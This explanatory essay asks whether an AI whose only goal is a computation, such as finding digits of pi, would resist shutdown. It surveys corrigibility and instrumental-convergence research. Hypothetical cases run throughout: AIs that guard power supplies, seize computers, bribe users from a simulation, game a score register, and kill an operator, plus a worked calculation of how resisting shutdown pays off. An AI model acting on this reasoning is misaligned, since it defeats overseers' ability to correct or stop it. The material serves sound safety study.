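# Whether an AI with a purely computational goal would still protect itself

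## What a purely computational goal is

A purely computational goal is stated wholly in terms of a mathematical object or a program's result, with no mention of physical things. Examples are proving a theorem and finding a digit of pi. AI theorists disagree about whether an AI that cared about nothing else would try to stop people from switching it off. Some think it would have no reason to, since nothing that happens to a computer can change a fact of mathematics. Others reply that a computation happens only when a machine carries it out, and that people can unplug machines. Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the goal itself.

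### Three ways to read one task

In binary, pi is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Mathematicians have formulas that give a digit far along the sequence without calculating all the digits before it. A researcher at Yahoo used one to find the two-quadrillionth binary digit, as Gizmodo reported in *Epic pi quest sets 10 trillion digit record*. If an engineer gave an AI the same task, what would count as success?

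On the abstract reading, the goal concerns the digit itself. The digit was already 0 or 1 before anyone built a computer, and a fire in the data centre wouldn't change it. No physical event can make the goal succeed or fail, including anything the AI does, so in this simple form the goal gives the AI nothing to do. More workable versions let the AI choose something, such as moves in a toy world (a simulated world with its own simple rules), and the mathematics of that world determines the score.

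On the event reading, the goal is that some physical machine carries out the computation, and many things can prevent that. When Alexander Yee and Shigeru Kondo checked a record they had set in 2010, they ran two digit-finding formulas on two computers to get 32 base-16 digits of pi, ending at roughly the four-trillionth place. The runs took 64 and 66 hours, according to Yee and Kondo's *5 Trillion Digits of Pi*. A power cut at hour 60 would have stopped either machine before it finished. Losing one machine would not have mattered much on this reading, because the other was computing the same digits and the goal is only that some machine does so. Once a machine has finished, nothing that happens afterwards can change the fact that the computation took place.

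On the output reading, the goal is that a screen displays the result, a disk records it, a checker accepts it or a person reads it. A dead monitor or a full disk is then enough to make the AI fail, even after a perfect computation. This difference matters to people who compete to calculate pi. Most of them use a program written by Yee, whose rules, in Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, don't allow a record if the digits are never saved. A machine could therefore run for months and get every digit right without setting a record.

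The output can also be produced without the computation. Yee's program puts a checksum on the file that contestants send in, because people have tried to cheat. If the goal is read as producing an output, a forged file that got past Yee would meet it without the computation being done. For a single binary digit, a coin toss would give the right answer half the time. An AI with this goal might therefore care about what the screen shows or what the judge accepts, and care little whether any machine does the mathematics.

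### Why resisting shutdown needs no fear of death

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The usual argument that AIs would protect themselves treats survival as an instrumental goal, so it doesn't assume that an AI minds dying.

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot on its way to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct and gets out of the way of a truck only because it couldn't bring the coffee if it were flattened. If destroying itself were somehow the best way to get the coffee delivered, the robot might do that more readily than a person would.

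Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist whose work started much of this discussion, argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He called such tendencies "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that word is misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want.

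In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has, in many scenarios, an instrumental reason to keep existing, because it could then act to make the goal more likely to come about. He expects this to hold for a wide range of goals and situations, but doesn't claim that it holds for all of them. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. He warns that it would turn on humanity if it expected that doing so would lead to more decimals being calculated. This AI's goal is for calculation to happen, so the example uses the event reading. The abstract reading would need a separate argument.

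The pi-calculating AI never finishes, and an AI that wants only one digit would not necessarily be safe once it had found it. If it could never be quite certain that its machine had made no mistake, it could keep checking the answer. Bostrom describes the same problem in a footnote about an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI keeps going if checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

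Two pieces of standard vocabulary make it easier to see where such arguments can break. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. A world-model is the agent's internal account of what exists and what its actions would cause. An agent that is unsure what will follow from an action *a* takes an average over the possible outcomes *o*:

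EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability the world-model assigns to *o* if the agent does *a*, and EU(a) is the expected utility of *a*, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Each reading of the pi task defines U in this formula differently. On the event reading, U is 1 if some machine completes the computation and 0 otherwise. On the output reading, U is 1 if the answer reaches the screen or satisfies the judge. On the simplest version of the abstract reading, U is the same in every outcome, so the formula ranks all actions equally and gives no reason to prefer staying on to being switched off.

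The reason can also disappear because of the world-model, whatever U is. If the world-model contains no off switch, the agent can't count shutdown among the consequences of its actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside its world is smaller than that world, and so can't hold an accurate, detailed model of all of it. The paper contrasts this agent with a man playing a video game, who can keep the entire game in his head. Because he isn't in the game, he can play it well without thinking about himself.

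### What it takes for a machine to compute

The event reading relies on the idea of a machine "carrying out" a computation, which is hard to define precisely. A computation is an abstract series of logical states, with rules for getting from one to the next, but a machine has only physical states, such as voltages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes one of the earliest accounts of how the two are related, which it credits to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its physical states to the logical states so that, whenever the rules lead from logical state s1 to s2, the system goes from a physical state that stands for s1 to one that stands for s2.

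The problem with this test is that a rock can pass it. As a rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock has "computed" the series 0, 1, 0, 1, as a simple circuit does when it keeps flipping a bit.

Later accounts rule out the rock by requiring more than a match on one occasion. Some require that the mapping would still have held if things had gone differently. The rock fails this test because at a given temperature it may warm up or cool down, depending on the time of day. Others require that the system's own state cause the next one, but the sun causes the rock's changes. A computer passes both tests because its designers built it so that a given input leads to the right next state, regardless of the day or the amount of sunlight.

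A machine fails this test when a hardware fault takes it from a state that stands for s1 to one that doesn't stand for s2. Yee and Kondo's main run took 90 days on Kondo's desktop computer, and their software caught and corrected one error, which they attributed to the hardware. Philosophers describe such cases differently. On the causal account, a faulty machine still computes something, but not the function its owner intended. The mechanistic account treats a computer as a mechanism with a job to do, so a faulty machine has failed to compute correctly. The difference hardly matters for an AI that wants a digit of pi worked out, because the faulty machine hasn't done the right calculation on either account.

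A computation depends on much that lies outside the computer. When a team from Linus Media Group calculated 300 trillion digits of pi, the run took 225 days. About 50 of those were downtime, mostly from causes such as power outages and unreliable air conditioning, according to Numberworld's *News* (2025). The run that beat it, to 314 trillion digits, took nearly 110 days of constant computation on a single server, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The physical implementation, meaning the hardware whose changing states carry out the computation, therefore needs electricity and cooling for months. An AI that wanted such a run to finish, and understood this, would have a reason to care about the power supply and cooling.

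An AI with a purely computational goal would not have to care about one particular piece of hardware, because the same computation can run on machines of quite different kinds, provided that their parts have the right organisation. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so keeping one physical machine intact need not matter much to them. On the event reading, then, protecting the hardware means making sure that some adequate machine keeps working on the problem. An AI with a reliable backup elsewhere could let its own machine shut down.

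Philosophers still dispute whether computation is in the physics or only in our description of it. John Searle argued that what a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Lerchner (2026) argues similarly in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper mainly about consciousness. He calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" and holds that there is no computation until someone divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. David Chalmers and Jack Copeland, by contrast, defend the stricter tests that the rock fails. Under those tests, what a machine computes is a matter of fact.

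This could matter for the event reading. If any mapping will do, an AI might decide that a warm rock has already computed its digit, which leaves it nothing to protect. But Copeland's objection has some force here. You have to know the computation before you can fit the rock to it, so an AI that doesn't yet know the digit can't get it from a rock. Lerchner's view doesn't obviously change this, since even a description that depends on an observer needs something physical to describe, and a server without power no longer goes through the states in question. The dispute makes the event reading less precise than it first looked, but it probably doesn't let the AI do without a working machine.

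### Which reading, and which system

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the argument that a machine can't play chess when it is off, so one whose goal is to play chess well should try to stay on. This argument assumes that the goal is about chess that is actually played (the event reading), and that the system's world-model represents the fact that being turned off ends the game.

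Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects the conclusion by denying that a chess program could ever meet the second condition. On this view, a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of possibilities its designers defined for it to look through. A chess program looks through board positions, so no amount of computing power will lead it to a plan for guarding its power cable.

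That seems right about ordinary chess programs. It is much less clear that it applies to Omohundro's robot, which he imagines considering futures in which someone turns it off, and the 2018 post addresses the possibility that designers might extend the search space. The two sides may be talking about different machines. To ask usefully whether an AI with a purely computational goal would protect its hardware, we need to specify which reading of the goal we mean (abstract, event or output) and whether the system's world-model contains only the mathematics or also the computer, the power supply and the people who can turn it off.

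## The case that an abstract goal gives no reason to survive

### One machine, two descriptions

In July 2018 the AI theorist Alex Mennen argued that an AI could be very good at solving problems in a toy world and still have no interest in the real world. He starts by noting that two quite different descriptions fit the same AI.

On the physical description, the AI is a program on a real computer, trying to get the computer that runs the toy world into a particular state. On the abstract description, the AI is a computational process in the mathematical sense, with no more location than the number seven, and it is trying to get a result in another such process, the toy world.

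Suppose the toy world has simulated gravity and simulated steel, and the task is to design a bridge that carries as much weight as possible. If the goal is described physically, the AI succeeds when a server's memory records a very strong bridge. A clever AI might reach that state in ways that have little to do with bridges, or it might do what Mennen feared and hack into other computers to get more computing power. If the goal is described abstractly, success depends on how much weight the chosen bridge carries under the toy world's rules. That is a mathematical fact, like the fact that a certain series of chess moves ends in checkmate. Adding servers, corrupting the memory or unplugging the machine would not change how much the bridge carries. Mennen concluded that an AI of this kind has no incentive to act on our world.

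His own example was hacking, but the argument applies to shutdown too. Suppose the AI has settled on a bridge design, and an engineer is walking over to switch it off. The utility function depends only on the design, so stopping her and letting her continue have the same expected utility, and the AI has no reason to stop her. Unlike the argument about ordinary chess programs, this one holds even if the AI knows exactly where the off switch is and what it does.

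Mennen didn't claim that every AI with a toy world would be like this. He said that AIs for which the abstract description is more accurate seem safer, and that steering development towards them could help delay dangerous AI. He also thought they would be useful. Engineers could give the toy world physics and materials close to our own, build the AI's designs in the real world, and correct the toy physics whenever a design failed. He worried, though, about designs that themselves contain agents. Such an AI also couldn't help people work out how to stop others from building a dangerous one, because that requires reasoning about the real world.

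Researchers disagree about how many jobs such an AI could do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found it hard to imagine a virtual world close enough to ours for solutions to carry over. Human engineers respect many constraints they would struggle to put into words, and the simulation would lack them. Mennen replied that many engineering tasks need no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have. Chess and theorem-proving suit his scheme best, because we can write down what counts as a solution without mentioning the future of the real world. Curing cancer means producing a living, healthy patient, and nobody knows how to define that as a property of a mathematical object.

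### Hibbard's simulated worlds

The idea of tying an AI's goal to a simulation predates 2018. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed that designers run a proposed AI in a simulated model of our world before building it, then explore the future it had created and look for dangers to people. He cites Bostrom's pi-calculating AI as one such danger.

In Hibbard's framework, time passes in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the list of all actions and observations so far is the history *h*. The utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and later numbers count for less in the total that the agent maximises. For the agent under test, Hibbard defines *u* on histories of the simulated world and adds a cut-off:

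u(h) = 0 whenever h is longer than T

Here T is the step at which the simulation ends. After that step nothing is worth anything to the agent.

The cut-off is meant to stop the agent from bribing users. The simulation comes from a model that another system has learned by watching real people, so the model may include the fact that people built a simulator and put an AI in it. The agent could then work out that it is in a simulation, and might offer to work for the users in the real world if they tamper with the simulation to raise its score. Hibbard therefore wants nobody to look at the simulation until it has finished. By the time a user reads the offer, the run is past step T and tampering can no longer raise the agent's score.

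He warns readers not to think of the agent as a person. A person confined to a simulation would want to act in the real world, but he writes that the agent would not, "except as a means to increase u' in the simulation", where u' is the simulated agent's utility function. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he thinks the greatest risk is that users will be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world for them.

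That exception matters a great deal for shutdown. A bribe is worth offering only if tampering with the computer would count as success. On Mennen's abstract description it wouldn't, because a tampered-with simulation is a different mathematical object, and the original keeps its score. So the agent Hibbard is guarding against seems to care about the run on the machine, which is closer to the event reading.

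Such an agent could have a reason to keep the machine on. Suppose a simulation runs for 100 steps and the agent expects to earn 1 point at each step, ignoring the discount for later steps. If someone cuts the power after step 40, the total is 40 points instead of 100, so an agent that cares about the run would want to prevent this if it could. Hibbard's cut-off ends this motive after step 100, but defining utility on a simulated world doesn't remove it before then. The motive is removed only if utility is defined on the abstract world that the simulation copies.

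### An oracle judged on an imaginary computer

A proposal from July 2015 comes closer to this. Its author, who writes under the name jimrandomh, wanted to build an oracle (an AI made only to answer questions) for mathematics. It would prove theorems, or find mathematical objects with a desired property and prove that they had it. He saw that the oracle would benefit greatly from getting better at solving problems, and that a carelessly designed one might try to take over computers to do so. His solution was to define "better" by what a program would do on an idealised computer, which exists only as mathematics, and to ignore what it would do on a real one.

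The definitions build on one another. Write M(p, q, t) for the state of the idealised computer when it has run program *p* on question *q* for *t* steps. The program has shut down by step *t* if M(p, q, t) is the state "halted". A question describes a property. An answer consists of an object and a proof that the object has that property, and it counts only if a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a proof is valid, accepts it. An oracle answers *q* in time *t* if it has halted by then with an answer that passes. Its strength is the probability that it manages this on a question drawn at random from some chosen distribution D:

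strength(p) = P(p answers q within t steps), with q drawn from D

Suppose D contains 1,000 equally likely questions and *t* is a million steps. An oracle that answers 600 of the questions within a million steps has a strength of 0.6. Its operators can now ask it for a stronger oracle, because having a strength above 0.6 and shutting down when finished is also a property of a mathematical object, in this case a program. If the oracle returns a program with a strength of 0.7 and a valid proof, they switch to the new program and ask again.

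None of these definitions includes a power supply. Searching for ways to break out of its machine would not make a program stronger, because the idealised computer has no outside to break into. Refusing to stop wouldn't help either, since an oracle that hasn't halted by step *t* has failed the question. The author claimed that his oracle could keep improving without taking over resources or tricking its operators, and that it would switch itself off after each improvement.

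He added that this was "not a guarantee". The oracle has to find a program that scores well, and the easiest might be a general problem-solver that probes for weaknesses wherever it runs, because probing is part of being good at solving problems. It would gain nothing from probing on the idealised computer, but its operators would run it on a real one. He suggested giving earlier proofs a higher score. A program would then score lower if it wasted time or used the time left between finding its proof and the deadline.

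The author credited Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, with the underlying idea of an AI that cares about a counterfactual ideal world and not about the real one "with the transistors in it". She meant it as a route to corrigibility, which means that an AI doesn't resist when the people in charge correct it or turn it off. The author said he hadn't found a way to make the idea work for an agent that maximises a utility function, so he tried it on an oracle. Mennen's toy-world AI is a utility maximiser, which is the harder case.

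### Whether a mathematical fact can be a goal

Some people think that the abstract reading doesn't describe a goal at all, because a goal has to be an event that something can bring about. "Everything is painted red" qualifies, because a machine could paint everything. "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't, because it is true whatever anyone does, and neither does "2 + 2 = 5", because nothing can make it true. They conclude that an AI with a purely abstract goal would have nothing to pursue, so it wouldn't resist shutdown or be useful.

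This seems right about a single fixed fact, such as a digit of pi. Mennen's bridge is different because the AI picks the bridge. In general, the AI chooses an input *x* to make the value of a fixed function *f*(*x*) as large as possible.

*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, an earlier design for a self-improving oracle, contains an example small enough to work by hand. The program gets the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9 and has to choose one or more numbers that add up to zero. The score f(x) is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't.

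| Numbers chosen (x) | Sum | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 13 | 0 |
| 4, 5, −3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5, −5 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, −3, −6 | 0 | 1 |

Four of the 63 possible choices score 1. Nobody can change the score of any choice, but an AI that wants a high f(x) can still choose 5 and −5 over 4 and 9.

Someone who thinks that goals must be events has a good reply to this. Although the function is abstract, choosing is an event that takes place in a physical machine. If the goal is that the machine chooses well, the machine has to stay on until it has chosen. Suppose the engineer is about to switch the AI off before it has picked any numbers. With no *x* there is no f(x), and if "no answer" is worth 0 to the AI, it has a reason to ask her to wait.

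Machines with different goals can behave identically, so it can be hard to tell from outside which goal a machine has. In one thought experiment, two machines both go round painting things blue. Someone then installs a button that would change human brains so that everything looks blue to people. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and carries on. A similar test would work on two machines that both answer "5 and −5". If we offered each a way to make the stored score read 1 whatever the answer is, a machine that cares about the stored score would take it. If we offered each a second power supply while it was still working, a machine that cares about finishing might accept it. Mennen's argument applies only to a machine that has no use for either offer.

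### Whether more computing power would help

Shah raised a version of this problem against Mennen. He said it isn't obvious why an AI that cares only about an abstract process wouldn't want more computing power. It could use the power for its own thinking, leave the toy world unchanged, and probably do better at its goal.

If the list has six numbers, a person can try all 63 choices on paper. With 60 numbers, there are more than a billion billion choices. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 36 years, and a thousand such computers would need about two weeks. The function is the same in both cases, but an AI with a thousand computers will find a good *x* much sooner. This seems to give the AI a reason to get a thousand computers and to stop anyone from switching off the ones it has. Shah thought Mennen would need an AI that wants the result of running itself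 on the virtual world with no modifications and no extra computing power, and he said this felt very hard.

Mennen replied that in his picture both the AI and the toy world are abstract. Nothing in our world has any causal influence on either of them, and people who run the program are only spectators. If the AI manipulated these spectators into running a similar AI with more computing power, that new AI would have more influence over the simulation on their computers, but the original abstract AI would have no more influence over the original abstract toy world than before.

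This seemed "very fatalistic" to Shah, and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. Mennen then asked Shah to imagine a mathematical structure containing a small world with physics much like ours. An AI in that world runs on idealised hardware and tries to arrange the rest of the world in some desired way. Humans simulate all this and copy what the AI does. The humans and their spare computers are not part of the mathematical structure, so if the AI spent time trying to influence them, it would only waste its own computing power within the structure. It would therefore drop any such plan it considered, and so would an accurate simulation of the AI on a real computer.

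Suppose the idealised AI has a million steps to design its bridge, and it spends 100,000 of them writing a message that begs the humans for a bigger computer. The message might work in our world, but the mathematical structure contains nobody to read it, and the AI has only 900,000 steps left for the bridge. Since only the bridge in the structure counts, the message uses up steps without improving the result. A message begging the humans not to turn off the computer would waste steps for the same reason.

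Mennen's second attempt made the idea clearer to Shah, though Shah wasn't sure it had changed any of his beliefs. The charge of fatalism doesn't seem to defeat the idea. The abstract AI's choice is a mathematical fact before anyone runs the program, but so is the next move of any deterministic chess program, which follows from its code and the position on the board. We still say that the chess program picks its move by comparing it with others. The odd part of Mennen's picture is that his AI wouldn't care whether anyone ever ran it.

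The reply depends on several assumptions, and Shah's objection applies again if any of them is false. One is that the limit on computing power is part of the mathematical problem. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* shows how designers might arrange this. Its scoring rule subtracts 0.000001 for each step a program uses, and a program that runs past a million steps scores nothing. A faster computer finishes the steps sooner but doesn't reduce their number, so it doesn't raise the program's score. It would raise the score if the rule counted seconds on a real clock instead.

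Mennen also assumes that the AI judges its actions by what they would achieve for the idealised AI. If it instead wants the best *x* that this particular machine will ever come up with, its scoring function can be just as mathematical, but extra computers would help it and a power cut would hinder it. Both systems can loosely be said to care only about mathematics, but only the one Mennen describes would be indifferent to shutdown.

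The argument also requires the simulation to be accurate. Hardware can fail, and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI theorist, objected that an AI searching for workable models of its toy world might find one that also includes our world. Even with perfect hardware, an AI given an abstract scoring function may not end up pursuing it. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* considers a bug that gives a program too high a score whenever it uses the computer's memory in a certain pattern. A self-improving program might learn the more general rule of doing whatever raises the variable that holds the score. The proposal treats serious harm from this as unlikely, and would keep the machine off the internet until it has produced its answer. But a program with that rule would fit Mennen's physical description, even though its designers had defined the score purely mathematically.

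### A reward function that nothing can corrupt

Researchers often use a simplified agent that seems, at first sight, to support Mennen. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes one whose reward function (the rule that scores each change in the world) is "Platonic". It sits outside the agent's universe, so nothing that happens in the universe can damage or alter it. The agent picks its actions by working out the value V of each state of the world:

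V(x) = max over a of Σ p(x, a, y) × (R(x, y) + γV(y))

Here *x* is the current state of the world and *y* is a possible next state. p(x, a, y) is the probability that action *a* leads from *x* to *y*, R(x, y) is the reward for that change, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, unless it equals 1. No action can change R, so the agent's utility function is safe whatever happens. Holtman points out that the agent therefore has no incentive to use resources to protect that function, even though it is superintelligent.

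Holtman contrasts this with an agent whose reward function is part of the world, where somebody could rewrite it. That agent uses its present reward function to judge a future in which it has a different one. Such a future usually looks bad, because the altered agent would be working towards something else, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the change. Earlier researchers had tested a design for a corrigible agent and found that it had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of that result to their use of the Platonic model, which he thinks partly misled them.

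But an agent that doesn't need to protect its reward function can still have reason to survive. In Holtman's running example, an agent manages a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car. It can build ten cars in each time step, for 20 points. Suppose that its reward function is perfectly safe, but someone is about to cut off the factory's electricity for good. (This threat is not in the paper.) Without power, the agent will earn nothing. If it could prevent the power cut by building nine cars for one step and using the remaining effort to guard the cable, it would lose 2 points in that step and keep earning 20 in every later one. In the formula, R stays the same, but the factory has no power in some of the states *y*, and the agent will avoid those states.

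This agent's reward function is out of reach, but it scores cars, which are physical. Mennen's argument requires what is scored to be out of reach too. We can't learn much from Holtman's model about whether an agent would protect its own hardware, because even in his fuller version the rest of the agent's computing machinery stays outside the universe, where nothing can break it.

Holtman's simulations are more informative about indifference, and Mennen's argument supports only indifference. Having no reason to resist shutdown doesn't give an AI a reason to accept it. Holtman corrected the factory agent's rewards to make it indifferent to a button that people can press to stop petrol car production. He then let the agent press the button itself or disable it, and varied how many cars it could build while doing so. When both options reduced production in that step by 1%, the agent left the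 button alone. When production stayed the same, the agent might press the button, disable it or leave it alone, since all three were equally good. When both options increased production by 1%, it always did one or the other.

An AI that is indifferent to shutdown could just as easily be tipped toward resisting it by a small preference about the physical world that its designers hadn't noticed. Holtman recommends building the machine and its button so that interfering with the button uses up substantial resources. This would deter Mennen's AI only if it valued those resources, and the only candidate is its supply of computing steps. While it is still working on the bridge, a plan to stop the engineer uses up steps it could have spent on the design, so it does slightly better by leaving her alone. Once it has found the best bridge it can and has steps to spare, that deterrent disappears unless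 the designers also reward it for finishing early, as in the proposal to reward the 2015 oracle for earlier proofs.

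## The case that a computation needs a surviving machine

### How Omohundro, Bostrom and Minsky word the goal

Mennen's AI doesn't care whether anyone ever runs it, but the best-known arguments for self-protection are about AIs whose goals require a working machine.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to win "as many games of chess as possible" against good players. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, and "as many as possible" means it has never won enough, so a future in which someone unplugs it has very low utility. Omohundro thinks that if the robot expected a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would look for a way to stop her permanently, and would be willing to kill her because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. For similar reasons, he expects it to store its data in several places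 and break into other computers for more processing power.

This goal isn't purely computational, since it mentions good players. A purely computational version would be to work out the best move in a given position. But the rules of chess already determine which move is best, so Omohundro's argument applies only if the goal requires a machine to work out the move (the event reading).

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from the year before, Omohundro says he doesn't care what the goal is, because every intelligent system faces the same pressures. But he has just defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal "by taking actions in the world". That definition excludes a system like Mennen's, which has no reason to act in the world.

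The talk also shows how much the wording of the goal matters. The robot stores the number of games it has won in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make that number as big as possible, it can stop playing chess and simply raise the number. Omohundro's remedy is to write the utility function in terms of what the designer wants to happen in the world. This removes the reason to cheat, but the robot still needs to stay on so that it can play.

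Bostrom's pi-calculating AI never finishes either, and his argument suggests it would want more than one good computer. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a superintelligence without rivals would want only enough computing power to run its mind and some virtual reality. More hardware would let the AI run faster and for longer, and it could use spare matter for backup systems and defences. Bostrom thinks even an AI that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space would want outside resources, because it could use them to defend that volume or to calculate better ways of using it. An AI that cared only about a calculation on one server would be in much the same position.

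*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the example closest to pure mathematics, which it credits, by way of a standard AI textbook, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

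The goal of Minsky's AI is for a machine to find a valid proof. Finding one is an event, whereas whether one exists is a mathematical fact that no supercomputer can change. But this goal doesn't fully explain why the AI would build supercomputers. If nothing could ever interrupt the AI and it didn't mind waiting, a laptop that found the proof in a million years would meet that goal as well as a planet-sized computer that found it tomorrow. One possible reason for the AI to hurry is that somebody might turn it off.

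### A job that takes 100 hours

Take a computation that needs 100 hours on one machine. In each hour there is a 1% chance that someone shuts the machine down for good, whatever happened in the hours before. The computation finishes only if the machine gets through all 100 hours:

P(finish) = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The AI could instead spend 5 extra hours on protection, perhaps by securing a second power supply or hiding from the people who might switch it off. If this cuts the risk to 0.1% an hour, the run takes 105 hours and its chances are much better:

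P(finish) = 0.999^105 ≈ 0.90

These probabilities are also the expected utilities on the event reading, so protection is much the better option. The two options have the same expected utility on the abstract reading.

The 90% figure is slightly too high because it applies the lower risk from the first hour. If the AI still faces the 1% risk while it sets up the protection, the figure is 0.99^5 × 0.999^100, or about 86%. That is still more than twice its chance without protection.

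Faster hardware would help in much the same way. On a machine ten times as fast, the job takes 10 hours, and even with no protection the AI has a 0.99^10 chance of finishing, which is again about 90%. This gives Minsky's AI a reason to hurry and quantifies Shah's worry about computing power. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark treats the two motives as one, arguing that an AI that wants better hardware will also want to preserve itself because shutdown would be "the ultimate hardware degradation".

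| What the AI does | Chance that it finishes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Spends 5 hours on protection, with the lower risk from the start | 90% |
| Spends 5 hours on protection, at the old risk until it is ready | 86% |
| Moves to a machine ten times as fast | 90% |

Resisting could also backfire, since engineers who catch an AI guarding its power supply may switch it off at once. Even if they always would, the AI in this example gains from trying unless its chance of being caught is above about 59%. At that point, it has a 41% chance of not being caught and then a 90% chance of finishing, which multiply to about 37%, the same chance of finishing it had without resisting.

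All these figures assume that a shutdown is permanent and destroys the work, which is often untrue. Linus Media Group's record pi calculation lost about 50 days to downtime and still finished. An AI that saves its progress, has no deadline and trusts people to restart it loses nothing from a pause, so the event reading gives it no reason to resist one.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

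The 100-hour job is a single invented case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a general result, so they built a mathematical model of an agent that can gain from taking resources.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent picks an action for each region, and the action and the current state together determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. Resources include energy, matter, machines and techniques. Some actions are possible only where the agent has put the right resources, and actions can use resources up or produce new ones. The agent can always choose to do nothing.

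It judges a plan by the state in which the universe ends up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and Uᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of region *i*, the agent is indifferent to that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live would leave it alone.

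Their answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan in one region that eventually produces at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels do. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch doesn't interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. This shows only that the agent might take them. To show that it will, they add the condition that the resources make possible a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could do without them. Every best plan then takes something from the region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

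They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells that hold 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the people's region is 1011, the agent's own region is 0000, and the agent cares only about its own. If it leaves the people alone, it has to burn two of its own cells to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns the people's four cells, it can turn all of its own into 1s and score 4. An agent that also cared about the people's region would still change nearly every 0 there into a 1 or burn it for energy, whatever the people wanted.

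In Minsky's scenario, the agent's own region would be a computer, and the best final state would be one in which the computer holds a proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the abundance of energy elsewhere in space isn't enough to make such an AI ignore us, as some people think it would. The agent would ignore the Earth only if taking its energy used more resources than it gained, and every square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. This is a good argument if the agent can always use more energy. But a machine with a 100-hour job might not need more than its own building supplies, and the stronger theorem doesn't apply once extra resources stop helping.

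On the simplest abstract reading, the agent is indifferent to every region, so no plan beats any other and the stronger theorem can't apply. The weaker theorem still applies. Some of the agent's best plans strip the Earth and others leave it alone, so indifference doesn't make this agent safe, just as it doesn't make Holtman's factory agent safe.

The event reading doesn't quite fit the model either, because the agent values only the final state of the universe. If a machine finishes its computation in hour 100 and a fire destroys every trace of it in hour 101, the computation has still happened, but the final state may be the same as if the machine had never started. For the computation to count, the agent's goal would have to include a lasting record of it. The agent would then have a reason to protect that record, as it would on the output reading.

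Survival is also awkward to represent, because the agent is outside its universe, where nothing can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest treating the agent as dead if certain regions enter certain states, after which it can no longer take any action that has an effect. They admit that such fixes are "somewhat ad hoc". This rule would give the agent a reason to keep those regions out of the fatal states. But they prove nothing about how often a real machine would be in that position, and they assume an agent that can always find the best plan.

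The blog post *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* welcomed the paper as a proof of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same instrumental ones. A commenter objected that mathematics can't prove this kind of claim. The paper offers toy models in which something like this convergence happens, and researchers would still have to find out how much depends on the details and how closely the models resemble reality. The blogger accepted the correction. The commenter still expected the result to hold in many other toy models and to matter in practice.

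### Which computations the world runs

Neither the 100-hour calculation nor the model of regions explains when a physical world contains a given computation. The philosophers' tests described earlier were meant to settle that, and to rule out counting a warming rock as a computer. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a formal theory of how an agent could determine which computations the physical world contains and make decisions accordingly.

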